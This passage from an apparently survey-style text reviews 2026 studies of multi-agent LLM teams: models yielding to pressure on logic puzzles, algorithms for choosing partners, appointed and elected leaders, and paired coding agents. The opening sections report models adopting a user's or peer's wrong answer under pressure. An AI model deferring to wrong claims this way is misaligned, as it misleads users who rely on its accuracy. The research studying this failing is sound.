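Labels and tone matter less when a model can check the claim itself. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured this with logic puzzles. A puzzle might ask which pet the Dane owns, and a scripted user would insist three times that it is the dog. A program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to prove the user wrong. The pressure in this study came from a user, though, and models may treat users differently from other agents.

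With reasoning switched off, eight models ended up adopting the user's wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On ordinary facts, the rate was 1.3%.

Yang and colleagues also split the harder puzzles into those a model could reliably solve and those it could not, based on its answers in other conversations before the user pushed back. The models gave in on 3.5% of the puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of those they could not. So when a model gave in, it usually had no reliable answer of its own and followed a user who sounded sure.

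Appeals to authority, popularity or emotion worked no better than plain repetition. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna to its maximum reasoning setting increased the share of harder puzzles it solved before any pressure from 24.4% to 98.1%, and reduced how often it adopted the user's answer from 12.5% to zero. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 also stopped giving in, though some of its replies on the largest puzzles were too long to finish.

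This test has the same limit as Soffer and colleagues' study because the user was always wrong. A model that cannot solve a puzzle may have good reason to listen to somebody who claims to have solved it, but it has no way to tell whether that person has. Hussain and Nielbo's results fit this explanation. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, models yielded to wrong peers much more often in subjects where they were less accurate, while model size made no detectable difference.

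### What a script leaves out

In a real dialogue, the model could question its partner. Birch could have asked Alder to read out the entry in the update log, and even a vague reply would have been informative. In one of the maze conversations, grok-3-mini challenged a partner's claim about a wall, and the partner looked again and found its mistake. A scripted partner never looks again, so these experiments can't show whether models know when to ask a question or can learn from the reply. Gong and colleagues' receivers did best when the researchers told them exactly where the upstream agent had gone wrong, which suggests that a good question could help more than a general warning.

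Many scripts also leave out the model's own side of the conversation. Ni tested this on questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly only some of the time. After a bare wrong note from another participant, the model gave up 27.6% of its right answers if it could not see its earlier work, but only 1.9% if it could. A correct note fixed 80.2% of its wrong answers when it could not see its earlier work, but only 23.3% when it could. An agent in a long dialogue normally sees everything it has already said, so it may be harder to mislead, and harder to correct, than these experiments suggest. The evidence is mixed, since answering before they saw the message did not protect Gong and colleagues' receivers.

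Live partners, unlike scripted ones, can also change their answers in response to each other, so a partner that agrees may only be repeating what it has just read. *Who Convinced Whom?* compared debate among three copies of a model with separate reconsideration by three copies. Debate raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on the agents' first answers, and unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common after debate than after separate reconsideration. After 12 rounds, the debaters' errors overlapped so much that three agents were equivalent to about one independent voter, while three agents that had not talked were equivalent to roughly two.

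## Learning from past results whom to consult

On the night of the fault, Birch had no track record for Alder because they had never worked together. If the two handled a hundred faults together, Birch could count how often Alder was right. The small models in *Who Convinced Whom?* gave weight to track records that the experimenters described to them. Building a record from experience is harder, because an agent learns about a partner only by consulting it, and each consultation with a poor partner does some harm.

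### Settling on a partner too soon

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), models delegated 50 simple sums, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each partner and how often each had been right. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. A sensible agent would try both for a while and then mostly use the better one.

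Fifty sums are too few to reliably tell a partner that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, so some wrong choices were inevitable. But Qwen2.5-7B often stuck with the worse partner even when that partner was right only 10% of the time.

Part of the trouble seems to be arithmetic. In a version with partners who were right 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B ended up mostly using the worse one in 50% of runs. Giving it the formula of a standard algorithm for such choices cut this to 23%. When a program did the calculation and showed the model the results, the figure fell to 0%, so the model could act on a good score for each partner but could not reliably calculate one.

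### Keeping score

Choi and colleagues' method, Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration (MACE), therefore takes the choice away from the model. A separate program keeps a record for every pair of agents and decides whom each agent consults:

```
for each possible partner:
    x = nine numbers describing the consultation
    value = xᵀ A⁻¹ b
    bonus = α · √(xᵀ A⁻¹ x)
consult the partner with the highest value + bonus
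the agent reads that partner's answer and revises its own
reward = ½ · [(new score − old score) + new score]
A = A + x xᵀ
b = b + reward · x
```

Six of the nine numbers in *x* measure how much the partner's latest answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's. The others are the partner's average past reward, the round and a constant. *A* stores how much data the program has on similar consultations, and *b* stores how they turned out. The bonus is large when there is little such data, so the program keeps trying partners it has little data on.

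The reward depends on how closely the agent's revised answer matches a reference answer, scored from 0 to 1. The agent receives 1 for correcting a completely wrong answer, 0.5 for keeping a right one, and a penalty of 0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

In the simplest case, *x* contains only the constant 1, so *A* is one plus the number of past consultations and *b* is the total of their rewards. Suppose α is 1 and Alder can consult two other agents, Cedar and Elm.

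| | Consultations | *A* | *b* | Value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Elm | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Elm, after one more | 4 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Cedar has the better record, but the program picks Elm because it has tried Elm only three times. After reading Elm's answer, Alder revises its own, and Alder's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The reward is ½ × (−0.2 + 0.4) = 0.1. Elm's total drops to 0.79, so Alder consults Cedar next.

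### Consulting a stronger model

Choi and colleagues tested MACE on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, with a team of GPT-5 and three much weaker models. The table shows the percentage of right answers after three rounds of consultation, while the program was still learning.

| Who chose the partner | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first answers) | 58–64 | 35 | 28 | 10 |
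| Chance | 71 | 44 | 40 | 34 |
| The model itself | 66 | 33 | 27 | 47 |
| MACE | 67 | 58 | 49 | 42 |

MACE helped Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B most, presumably by sending them to GPT-5 more often. It helped GPT-5 no more than choosing partners at random did, which is unsurprising because its partners had little to teach it. When GPT-5 chose for itself, it consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 cases. Past results can therefore direct weak agents to a strong one, but here the program identified the strong agent for them.

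In another test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one passage, and only two of the passages contained the evidence needed to answer the question. MACE teams averaged 39.4 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 33.4 when partners were chosen at random and 28.1 when the models chose them. Without the bonus for trying unfamiliar partners, MACE scored only 26.6, so its advantage depended on the bonus.

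However, the evidence went to different agents for each question, so there was no reason to remember any particular agent as a reliable partner. MACE mostly learned to favour partners whose answers differed from the agent's own, which is useful but depends more on the answers than on who gave them.

### Partners who keep their knowledge

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave agents a reason to remember their partners. In their PeerMem study, six copies of one model each receive a passage. The same two agents get the evidence every time, but the agents aren't told which two. Each agent first answers alone. Then, in each of three rounds, it chooses one agent's latest answer to read, possibly its own, and revises its answer.

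The team first works through 40 questions while MACE builds its records. MACE starts the next 40 with either those records or empty ones, and keeps learning in both cases. Chu and colleagues ran this procedure 12 times for each of two models, with different agents holding the evidence. The table compares saved and empty memory, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect of saved memory | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
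|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that went to another evidence holder | +4.88 points (0.77 to 9.00) | +4.09 points (1.80 to 6.37) |
| Reward lost by not choosing the best partner | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Final answer score, out of 100 | −1.26 points (−3.15 to 0.62) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to 1.04) |

Memory changed whom the agents consulted, but Chu and colleagues detected no gain in the accuracy of their answers.

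As a control, some teams started with shuffled memory, in which each record about a partner was assigned to a different partner. If correct memory did no better than shuffled memory, the agents would not be benefiting from knowing which partner was which. With Qwen3-32B, teams lost less reward with correct memory than with shuffled memory, by 7.4% of the loss with empty memory (interval 2.5 to 12.3). With Gemma 4 31B the difference was 4.7%, but the interval included zero. Neither model's answers clearly improved. The control was also incomplete. About a third of the records learned about evidence holders were still assigned to an evidence holder after the shuffle, partly because each agent's record of itself stayed in place.

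During the first 40 questions, the researchers also let the models choose whom to consult. Agents running on Gemma 4 31B, a much newer model than most of those in Choi and colleagues' tests, each consulted the same agent almost every time. Qwen3-32B varied its choices a little more, but it scored 25.2, compared with 27.3 when it chose at random.

### From the right partner to the right answer

Consulting evidence holders could have raised team scores much further. On Qwen3-32B, evidence holders' first answers scored about 53 out of 100 and the other agents' about 15, for a team average of about 28. If every agent had copied an evidence holder, the team would have scored about 53, but with saved memory it finished at 34. On Gemma 4 31B, evidence holders began at 37, but the team began at about 16 and ended at 15, so three rounds of consultation did not improve its score.

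Even with memory, Qwen3-32B agents that consulted another agent found a better answer than their own only 21% of the time. When the two answers differed, the agent adopted its partner's 26% of the time, no more often than without memory. The agents exchanged only short answers, without passages or reasoning, so they had little basis for deciding which answer was right. One Gemma agent correctly answered that Ferocactus and Silene are both plants, then consulted an evidence holder and switched to its reply, "Insufficient information". The agent had chosen the right partner but gave up a correct answer, which fits the gap Pappu and colleagues found in teams between identifying an expert and using one.

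Still, the study was probably too small to detect the expected gain. On Qwen3-32B, reading an evidence holder's answer changed an agent's score by about 5 to 7 points more than reading another agent's. Memory redirected only about 5% of choices, so the expected gain is roughly 0.3 points per round, or less than one point over three rounds. The confidence interval for Qwen3-32B's final score is almost four points wide. The result therefore shows that a small shift in whom agents consult helps little when they make poor use of what they read, but not that partner memory is useless.

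### When the evidence moves

A record can also go out of date. In a further test on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues let the agents learn for 40 questions. In half of the conditions, the researchers then gave the evidence to two agents that had previously held irrelevant passages.

The main comparison left it uncertain whether memory became less helpful when the roles changed (estimated difference −1.38 points, interval −3.50 to 0.73). Among teams whose roles changed, those with memory scored 1.50 points lower than those without (interval 0.20 to 2.79 lower). This suggests that outdated memory does some harm, although it was one of many exploratory comparisons. The agents chose to reread their own answers 5 points more often and did not keep returning to the former evidence holders.

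PeerMem also leaves open whether agents can learn which partner is more capable, since its six agents all ran on the same model and differed only in the information they held. A separate program did the learning, using a reference answer after every revision. The agents in MACE did not do their own learning either. Real collaborations usually have no reference answers, though some provide a substitute. In the bookshop, for example, whether payments resume shows whether a repair worked, but this gives only one result per repair, after the argument is over.

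MACE may eventually work without reference answers. Choi and colleagues applied the preferences it had learned on one set of questions to a harder set, without further feedback. It scored 19.9, compared with 17.8 for random choice. But in that test MACE was again judging answers rather than tracking which partners had been reliable.

### Remembering who is good at what

MACE and PeerMem keep no separate record for each kind of task, so an agent that is excellent at databases and poor at web design would get a single reputation that hides the difference. Psychologists call a team's shared knowledge of who knows what transactive memory. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, built a version for AI agents, with a profile of each agent's specialities, estimated proficiency at each type of task and history with other agents. Their teams improved over long series of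 tasks, but the teams also stored past cases and reusable procedures, so the overall gain does not show how much the profiles contributed.

Other methods focus on the partner's record. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) and *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) count successes and failures. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), the model instead describes its partner's character.

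| Method | Record of a partner | Feedback it needs | Ability that varies by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ-Mem | Right and wrong answers, and which partners tend to be right together | Whether each partner was right, including those not chosen | Gives more weight to results on similar tasks |
| CADMAS-CTX | Successes and failures for each skill and type of task | A verdict on the chosen partner's work | Keeps a separate record for each type |
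| Explicit Trait Inference | Ratings from 1 to 7 on eight traits, with reasons | The partner's actions and their outcomes | Keeps one overall profile |

In Σ-Mem, a past success adds to a partner's score for the current task and a failure subtracts from it. Σ-Mem weights each result by the square of the similarity between the past task and the current one, so a result with a similarity of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.3. Results count less as they age.

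Feng and colleagues trained the system with three small partners specialising in mathematics, answering questions from documents, and code. They then tested it on six sets of questions from other subjects. Choosing the partner with the best record, before seeing any answers, scored 60.7%, compared with 57.5% for always using the best single partner and 59.1% for a majority vote. Knowing in advance which partner was best on each test would have scored only slightly higher, at 60.8%.

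The method worked less well when partners' reliability changed. After a nearly complete shift in which partner was reliable, memory raised the accuracy of a Qwen3.5-9B model choosing among the answers from 71.0% to 77.0%. When the history was evenly split between the old pattern and the new one, memory lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 66.0%, and three of the other four models also did worse. Feng and colleagues say that the memory accurately recorded an ambiguous history. That is fair, but an agent whose partner is changing would still be better off ignoring the memory.

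CADMAS-CTX sorts tasks by difficulty, by whether they depend on other steps and by whether they need tools. Qiao shows why difficulty matters with two older models. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on easy coding problems (91.2% to 89.5%) but much lower on hard ones (38.0% to 56.5%), so an agent choosing between them should first check how hard the problem is.

CADMAS-CTX subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, whereas MACE adds a bonus. Suppose one partner has succeeded in 9 of 12 similar tasks and another in 3 of 4. Both have a success rate of 75%, but after the penalty they score about 0.69 and 0.65. An agent delegates only if a partner beats its own score by more than 0.05, so an agent with a score of 0.62 would delegate to the first partner but not the second. This avoids reckless delegation, but an agent may never find out how good a new partner is.

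On SWE-bench Lite, a test of repairing real software, CADMAS-CTX solved 31.4% of the tasks, compared with 22.3% for a system with one record per skill. Qiao also reports a gain from 38.1% to 44.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but those figures need checking. By the task counts given for each difficulty level, the simpler system would have had to solve about 32 medium tasks to reach its overall score, and there were only 25.

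Of these methods, only Explicit Trait Inference has the language model itself judge its partner. After each interaction, the model rates four traits related to competence, such as ability and reliability, and four related to warmth, such as trustworthiness. The distinction matters because a capable partner can still be uncooperative, which requires a different remedy than a lack of competence.

Abdurahman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B in 50-round games against scripted opponents that differed in how often they cooperated and how often their actions succeeded. In a game that rewards cooperation, the model fell 65% short of the best possible payoff when it only reasoned about past rounds, and 15% short when it also wrote down ratings. In a game with a temptation to cheat, its accuracy at judging opponents' competence rose from 0.69 to 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it wrote down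 ratings.

So a small model can recognise a competent partner from experience, at least when it must state its judgement and can see the result of every action. But the opponents' traits stayed fixed throughout each game, and competence meant only that an action was likely to succeed. Recognising that a partner knows more about expired certificates than about software updates is harder, and a single rating for overall ability would not show that difference.

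## Teams with an appointed or elected leader

Agents need many shared tasks to learn whom to trust, and most current methods also require known answers to those tasks. A team can avoid both requirements by giving one agent the final say from the start, but whoever appoints the leader can still choose badly, as when Alder leads in the bookshop example. An appointed leader has to add something the other agents would not have managed on their own.

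### A manager who can send work back

Many multi-agent systems include a manager that reviews the other agents' output and can return it for revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether this power improves business reports on gaming laptops. Two teams reported on each of 43 laptops, using its specifications and customer reviews. In both teams, a researcher gathered the facts, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer produced the report and a critic checked it. A manager passed the work from one to the next.

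In one team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the other, which the researchers call flat, the manager could only comment. The researchers filled the roles at random from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the same assignment for both reports about a given laptop. The same five models then graded every report from 1 to 5 for utility (recommendations, analysis of causes and strategic depth) and for writing clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness).

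| Average per report | Flat team | Manager could order revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Length in words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat team scored higher on utility (*d* = 0.42) and on writing clarity (*d* = 0.34), where *d* is the average difference in score between the two teams' reports on the same laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both gaps are only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. The team with the more powerful manager used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and 51.5% more tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write.

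Revision seems to have caused the loss. The writer's first draft under the powerful manager was about as long as the flat team's report and hedged about as much. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft contained 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 than the first. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft, so the writer was mostly softening its claims and adding qualifications. It did this even though there was no penalty for ignoring the manager.

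Each order to revise was also associated with a 0.14-point drop in writing clarity. This evidence is weaker, because managers may have sent back the worst drafts, and excluding the three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision halves the drop. In the 11 runs where the manager ordered no revisions, the reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though the difference could be due to chance.

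Whether the manager's authority caused the hedging is less clear. The flat team worked in a fixed order that ended with the critic, so its writer had no chance to revise the report in response to the critic's comments. The experiment therefore compares revising on a manager's orders with not revising at all. A suggestion from an equal might have produced the same hedging. The powerful manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the other manager read only the latest output.

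The grades are uncertain too, because models gave them. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which, they preferred the flat team's report about half the time, in 21 of 39 choices. One person preferred it 14 times out of 20 and the other 7 times out of 19. Some of the hedging may have been appropriate, since a report could be based on as few as five customer reviews.

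Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. They did not test the first half of this claim. A manager could easily check only the list of specifications in each report, and 85 of the 86 reports restated every specification correctly, so there was almost nothing to fix. The researchers propose a follow-up in which a failed check, rather than the manager's judgement, triggers a revision.

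### Whether the leader has anything to check

The claim about verification is partly meant to reconcile two earlier studies with opposite results. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) found that flat teams did better than teams with a leader. The flat teams discussed each question and then voted. In the other teams, a leader told each agent how to approach the question, read the answers and made the final decision, and could overrule the majority. Across four tests and four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, flat teams scored 5.26 percentage points higher on average. The difference was statistically significant on questions about common sense and strategy, but not on those about social situations or hate speech.

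In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) organised agents like a company and usually found the reverse. Three executives plan the work and choose the workers. A drafter writes an answer, sometimes with help from a reviewer and a specialist, and a final layer formats the answer as required. In the flat version, the executives, the workers and the agent that writes the final answer all discuss the question as equals. The table shows the flat team's score, then the company's.

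| Model | SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | MuSR (reasoning about long stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 28.8 → 63.4 | 50.3 → 69.0 | 62.5 → 64.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 → 63.1 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 69.0 → 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 → 44.8 | 14.6 → 32.6 | 37.4 → 34.0 |

The company structure helped even the small Llama model on two of the three tests, so model size does not explain the conflicting results. Agachan and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps on tasks with short answers that a leader can verify, while flat teams do better on open-ended and social tasks. But Muralidharan and colleagues' flat teams had their clearest advantage on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which also have short answers.

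A better explanation may be that a leader helps when it has something to check the answer against. In SQuAD 2.0, either the passage contains the answer or the question has none, so the leader can compare the draft with the text. Common-sense questions come with no passage, so the leader has only its own opinion to weigh against the team's. If the leader is no more capable than the others, overruling them replaces several opinions with one and loses the benefit of voting. MuSR questions come with a text, but answering them requires weighing clues, and the company structure lowered the scores of two of the three models on that benchmark.

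*OrgAgent* also changes much more than who has authority. SQuAD 2.0 scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, and gives credit for recognising that a question has no answer. An agent that tidies up the final answer could raise this score without improving the reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B alone scored only 26.6, so low for a reading test that the form of its answers was probably a large part of the problem.

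*OrgAgent*'s company structure used 46% to 79% fewer tokens than its flat team, the opposite of what Agachan and colleagues found. But "flat" means different things in these studies. *OrgAgent*'s flat team held a discussion among seven agents, whereas Agachan and colleagues' flat team, which wrote laptop reports, passed its work along once.

In open-ended work, a leader might also narrow the range of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents wrote research proposals. Groups of equals playing junior researchers produced the most varied proposals, scoring 8.08 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set contains. Groups of experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65, though their proposals received higher ratings for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Groups led by a senior expert converged strongly, but so did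 groups with no roles, so the leader was not the only cause.

### Leadership styles written as rules

A leader can also manage the discussion without judging the answers. In *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026), the leader is a program that follows explicit rules. Three copies of one model, each with its own instructions on how to reason, answer a question separately. The program then decides whether they should explore further, revise their answers or stop.

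Kwak based the rules on three leadership styles from research on human organisations. A transactional leader compares each answer with a standard and either accepts it or demands a revision. A transformational leader announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore. A situational leader responds to the state of the team:

```
if the answers differ, or they agree but the reasons conflict:
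    have the agents explore other lines of reasoning for one round
settle on an answer once two of the three agents agree
```

Kwak tested the three leadership styles with three models on four sets of questions, and compared each of the 36 combinations with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. Leadership produced a significant gain in only two, both with Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. On those questions, the vote scored 42.7%, the transformational leader 48.3% and the situational leader 51.3%. Discussion without a leader scored 43.3%, and only the situational leader did significantly better than that. The transactional leader almost always kept the majority's first answer, so its score stayed within 1.3 points of the vote's in every comparison.

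A leader can repair a wrong majority answer or spoil a right one, so its gain over the vote is

(share of majorities wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled).

Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, the situational leader corrected 14.0% of the wrong majority answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the leader helps only if the majority is initially wrong on more than about 23% of questions. Llama 4 Scout's majority was wrong on 57% of the social questions, and the leader corrected 28.5% of those mistakes, compared with 4.1% for free discussion.

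Kwak proposes that direction helps only when the first majority is often wrong, the agents are able to find the right answer, and free discussion does not already lead them to it. Two further tests did not meet all three conditions. On hard mathematics problems, the first majority among Llama 4 Scout agents was wrong 40% of the time, but free discussion corrected 41% of those mistakes and the situational leader only 28%. Adding the leader therefore lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. On contested moral dilemmas from Reddit, the answer counted as right was the most popular verdict, which the agents could not work out by reasoning. Neither the leader nor free discussion corrected more than a few percent of the mistakes.

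The rule for when to intervene also mattered. A program that chose the same kinds of action at random repaired 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for the situational leader on the same questions. Kwak also tried a language model as coordinator, free to write any message. With this coordinator, teams of Gemma 4 31B scored 5.7 to 8.3 points below the vote on all four sets of questions, which made it less safe than a simple rule that reopens discussion when agents disagree.

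The evidence that leadership can help under these conditions comes from a single combination of model and questions, and Kwak presents the explanation as a hypothesis. Across 24 settings, the leader's advantage in repairing mistakes correlated strongly (0.79) with its gain in accuracy over free discussion, but some correlation is unavoidable because repaired mistakes are part of that gain. While working, a team can see only whether its members disagree, and the situational leader uses that signal.

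### Central control, equal peers or a single agent

These teams mostly answered questions or wrote from material collected for them. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and respond to the results. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each structure the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

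In the centralised teams, workers reported only to a lead agent, which the researchers call an orchestrator. The decentralised teams debated until they reached a consensus. An earlier version, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives these average success rates:

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
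| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The structure of the task mattered much more than whether the team had a leader. In financial analysis, one worker could read regulatory news while another went through company filings, and teams did far better than a single agent with or without a leader. Crafting an item, by contrast, often took only three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could have checked either immediately, and the discussion used up budget the team needed for the task.

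Kim and colleagues credit orchestrators with catching errors. They estimate from records of the agents' work that, relative to a single agent, errors grew 4.4-fold in centralised teams, 7.8-fold in decentralised ones and 17.2-fold in teams whose members never communicated. But teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. If a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents is unlikely to improve the result, because there is less left to gain and coordinating them still adds overhead. This rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in two sets of software and command-line tasks. On office tasks, however, decentralised teams did better than a single agent, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. A team also doesn't always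 help when a single agent scores below 45%. On the command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time and centralised teams 27.8%.

The published paper calls the threshold "a practical selection rule" and not a universal principle. The threshold also depends on the fixed budget, which left each team member with less computation than an agent working alone, so teams with a larger budget might do better. Still, as models improve, a single agent will pass 45% on more tasks, and teams will increasingly be useful mainly for work that is too hard for one agent or that splits into separate parts.

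### Whether the strongest model should lead

In a small test, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong leader. They mixed stronger and weaker models from the same developer on the web-search task. With models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a weak leader with strong workers did better than a strong leader with weak workers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 leading a team of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 32% when every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

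The comparison favours the workers because each team has several of them and only one orchestrator, so replacing the workers changes most of the team. The advantage over an all-strong team also did not appear with OpenAI's or Google's models. In a wider set of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

Decentralised teams coped better with members of unequal ability. Mixed teams of OpenAI models succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 50% for strong models alone. For Google's models, the figures were 42% and 43%. The weaker members apparently did little harm when all the agents debated and voted. They may have recognised the better answers, or the strong members may have done most of the useful work. The researchers favour the second explanation for the small average gain in the wider set.

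In the maze experiments, by contrast, pairs usually did better when the stronger model sent the first message, probably because that message shaped the rest of the conversation. An orchestrator in a web search mainly assigns searches and combines the findings, and a weak worker may never find the page the team needs.

### Letting the agents elect a leader

An election could let agents use what they know about each other to choose their own leader. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of which was presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, tests this in a fishing game. Eight agents share a stock of up to 100 units. In each of up to six rounds, they decide privately and at the same time how much to take. The remaining stock then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a limit of 100. Each agent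 wants a large catch, but if they take so much that the stock falls too low, the game ends and they all lose.

In groups that hold elections, four agents stand as candidates and the other four vote. Each candidate has an assigned set of values, ranging from altruistic (putting the group first even when the candidate itself loses out) to competitive (trying to do better than the others). Before each round, the candidates propose policies, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The winner leads the discussion and reports on the catch, but it cannot force anyone to follow its policy.

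Across the three models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader. That last figure averages over good and bad fixed leaders, which performed very differently. These are the results for GPT-4o when its instructions encouraged honesty:

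| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, prosocial (values both its own catch and the group's) | 221 | 5.8 |

Electing a leader therefore protected the group from a bad appointment but did not work as well as the best appointment. Electing groups also differed from leaderless groups in more than having a leader. Half their members were candidates with assigned values, and these candidates fished too. The altruists among them sometimes took almost nothing, which would preserve the stock whoever won. Testing a group with the same eight personalities and no vote would have shown how much of the gain came from leadership.

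The best values for a leader may also depend on the game. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) simulated a colony on Mars whose members must contribute to maintaining its shared systems while they collect points for themselves. According to Faulkner and colleagues' account of that work, less altruistic leaders were generally better for the colony's survival, possibly because they pressed the others to contribute.

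The candidates in each group's fishing votes all ran on the same model and differed only in their assigned values, so the votes did not track competence. Voters usually chose altruistic or prosocial candidates, and the competitive ones often got no votes. The voters could tell which policies would preserve the fish stock, but that meant judging a proposal rather than the ability of the agent that made it.

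Winning an election did not bring an agent much more attention. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents mentioned each candidate or chose it to speak next, and found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates. In some groups, individualistic candidates who won few votes were more central to the discussion than the prosocial ones. An experiment to test whether agents can elect their most capable member would need candidates with the same goals but different abilities, and voters who had seen some of their work.

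## Coding agents on shared software projects

Agents that write code for the same program can overrule a partner without persuading it, by changing the same lines. The agents in the fishing game could ignore their leader's policy but could not undo each other's catch. A benchmark has measured how pairs of coding agents cope when they can overwrite each other's work, and several companies have described what happened when they put dozens or hundreds of agents on one project.

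### Two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents must each add a new feature to a real open-source program. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a version of the program that contains both, but the features usually require changes to the same code.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program. Neither can open the other's copy. Either agent can send a message without waiting for a turn, and the message appears in its partner's next prompt. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the changes fit together and every test passes. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

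The table shows the share of tasks completed. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

| Model | One agent | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across the five models, the number of completed tasks fell 46%, from 1,039 to 558. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30%, and an appendix gives 41% after adjusting for difficulty, but the counts support the 46% figure. As in the mazes, good solo performance did not guarantee good teamwork. MiniMax-M2 was a middling coder on its own and lost the largest share of its successes, 61%.

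Some of the loss comes from the agents' isolation. Programmers on a real project can normally look at each other's work, but these agents had only a partner's description of it.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, we would expect about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, based on the two-agent rate, so the larger teams did worse than the extra work alone would explain.

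### Promises, questions and wrong beliefs

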